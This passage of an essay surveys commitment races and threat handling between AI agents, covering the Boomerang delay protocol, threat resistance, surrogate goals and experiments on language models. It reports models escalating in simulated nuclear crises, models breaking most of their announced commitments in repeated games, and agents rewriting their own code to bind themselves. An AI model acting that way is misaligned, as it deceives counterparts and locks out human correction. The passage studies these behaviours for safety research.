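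An updateless agent can avoid being reckless by adopting, from the start, a policy of looking first and then responding, or of responding only to certain kinds of news. But it chooses that policy using its early beliefs, which may leave out something important. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad he hadn't been able to bind himself.

### A delay before commitments bind

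The proposed Boomerang protocol would give agents time to withdraw their commitments. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or one run by an international body, which records when each commitment arrived. Every commitment stays provisional for a fixed time, say a minute. Before that time is up, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. Only the agent that committed later may make its decision depend on the other agent's.

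Suppose Alice commits to driving straight in a game of chicken, and a second later Bob, who hasn't seen this, does the same. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can decide to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. She keeps her commitment, and he swerves. The same protocol could have saved Schelling's house sale, since whoever posted the later of the two crossing letters could have taken it back.

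The decisions have to be secret. If Bob could prove that he had already decided to drive straight, he might frighten Alice into withdrawing, and the two would again be racing to commit first. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment, which gives Bob a reason to keep his decision secret.

Speed is still an advantage under this protocol, since Alice gets her way by being a second faster. Bob might refuse to withdraw to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol also works only if agents use it, and an agent can avoid its delay by altering its own code to bind itself, so the shared system has to be easier to use or more credible than the alternatives. Finally, a timestamp can't settle who came first if two agents have predicted each other's commitments before either publishes anything.

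### Seeing a threat and refusing to pay

An agent could also try to make threats against it not worth issuing. Threat resistance, a known disposition not to give in to them, differs from strategic incapacity, which is an inability to perceive, understand or respond that helps a bargainer because the other side knows of it. A pedestrian who hasn't seen the car can't respond to it. A resistant pedestrian sees the car and could step back, but drivers know that she won't do so for a driver who is merely trying to scare her. (A law against paying pirates falls somewhere in between, because a shipowner can understand the demand but can't lawfully meet it.)

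Being able to see protects the pedestrian from accidents. If a driver's brakes fail, she can jump clear, since he isn't threatening her and she has nothing to gain by standing her ground. But this gives other drivers a reason to pretend that their brakes have failed, a trick that wouldn't work if she weren't looking.

Threats are also hard to distinguish from hard bargaining. When Schelling's house seller swears to accept no less than $19,000, he is strictly speaking making a threat, since turning down a lower offer would hurt both sides and he would rather not do it. An agent that never gave in to such threats would miss many ordinary deals. To do better, it needs to estimate what it would get if nobody made threats, and two agents can disagree about that, just as A and B disagreed about their 100 units.

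The ROSE value is an attempt to calculate such a baseline for games in which the players can pay each other. Under some older rules, a player gets a larger share by acquiring a way to hurt the other more. Under the ROSE value, neither player's payoff changes if one acquires a button that only destroys some of what the other has. A player who could gain $10 by an action that costs the other $100 can still collect about $10 for not taking it, which seems reasonable because he is giving up something he really wanted to do. But the rule is still vulnerable to threats that depend on what the other player does, because these are hard to distinguish from offers of a reward. Some games also have several ROSE values, so the players have to bargain over which to use.

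Resisting does more harm to the resister when the other side has already committed. Suppose a traffic light lets the pedestrian and the driver take turns, so that each averages 2 points. A driver who ignores the light gets 3 if pedestrians always wait for him. To reduce his average to 2, they have to walk out in front of him one time in eight. A pedestrian who does this against a driver who won't stop averages −3/8 (7/8 × 1 − 1/8 × 10), whereas she would get 1 by always waiting.

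She accepts that loss so that other drivers will obey the light. Let s be the share of drivers who would ignore it whatever she did. Resisting then gives her 2(1 − s) − 3s/8. If she always waited, every driver would ignore the light and she would get 1, so resisting is better only when s is below about 42 per cent. If she values a collision at −1000, s has to be below 0.8 per cent. The policy therefore suits only an agent that can survive the occasional fight.

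An agent that ignores every threat also ignores legitimate penalties, such as a fine for jaywalking in the pedestrian's case. Treaties and contracts, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives as cases where credible commitments are useful, depend partly on the parties expecting to suffer if they break them. A resistant agent could make an exception for penalties that it would have agreed to in advance. It would then have to judge which penalties qualify, and a blackmailer would have reason to present his threat as one of them.

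### Making the threat harmless

A threatener who is refused may still carry out the threat. A surrogate goal is meant to make carrying it out harmless. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed it in 2016, and the name to Tobias Baumann.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain surrogate goals with the example of a businessman, Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob can have his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out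 this threat, Bob loses nothing.

In the street example, this would be like replacing the car with a foam one that pedestrians still feared as much as steel. That fear is hard to maintain. If Bob's agent takes the burning of money less seriously because it doesn't hurt Bob, Alice will go back to the advertisements.

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, defines this as a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, whereas Yudkowsky's rule depends on a view of the fair share. The change can also leave their bargaining power as it was. But a surrogate goal doesn't discourage threats, because it leaves the threatener's chances of success intact.

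Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or face damaging rumours. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to each kind of threat. Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, made models respond much more similarly to the two kinds of threat.

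A three-step procedure worked about as well. The model first decides whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context. The fresh context keeps the model from seeing that the original threat was harmless, because the researchers feared that knowing this would make it less inclined to give in. They also tried a version with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting. On 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

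In early trials, some models never gave in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote their prompts to counter both tendencies, so the main results are weak evidence of how models respond to threats by default. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old. Since nobody played Alice, the experiment doesn't show whether a threatener would really switch to burning money.

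An agent may also have to adopt a surrogate goal early, because it may be unable to do so once it has committed to a way of bargaining. DiGiovanni worries that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, will lock in commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. His *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how he would test models for this.

### Language models in a confrontation

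Unlike Kokotajlo's cowards, the models studied by Payne (2026) in *AI Arms and Influence* did not give in to credible threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models did sometimes reduce the level of violence. Conflict accelerated when both sides were highly credible, even though a resistant agent counts on its firmness to discourage threats.

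Models seem more timid in abstract games. Of the 25 that Affonso tested, 20 scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. He thinks this fits with training that penalises extreme outputs. The index combines results from chicken, a high-stakes version of chicken and two games about communication, so it doesn't show how often the models swerved. If they were as cautious in chicken as the index suggests, an opponent that committed first could exploit them. The difference from Payne's results may come from the setting, since telling a model that it leads a nuclear power probably encourages it to stand firm.

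Payne's models could signal what they intended, but nothing held them to it. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measures how often models broke their announced commitments in repeated games. In a game called Diners, a GPT model and a Llama model each broke more than 95 per cent of theirs, while a Claude model broke all of its commitments in the first round and about 19 per cent in the later ones. In a public goods game, the GPT model broke 97 per cent in the first round and 5 per cent in the last. An opponent would be unwise to give way to announcements like these, so a commitment race would need a more binding commitment, such as the altered code Kokotajlo has in mind.

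Neither Payne nor Affonso let a model choose not to find out what its opponent had done. Poulsen and Roos gave people that choice, and most learned to use it within 15 rounds. The same game would be easy to run with AI agents and would directly test whether they discover the advantage of not looking.
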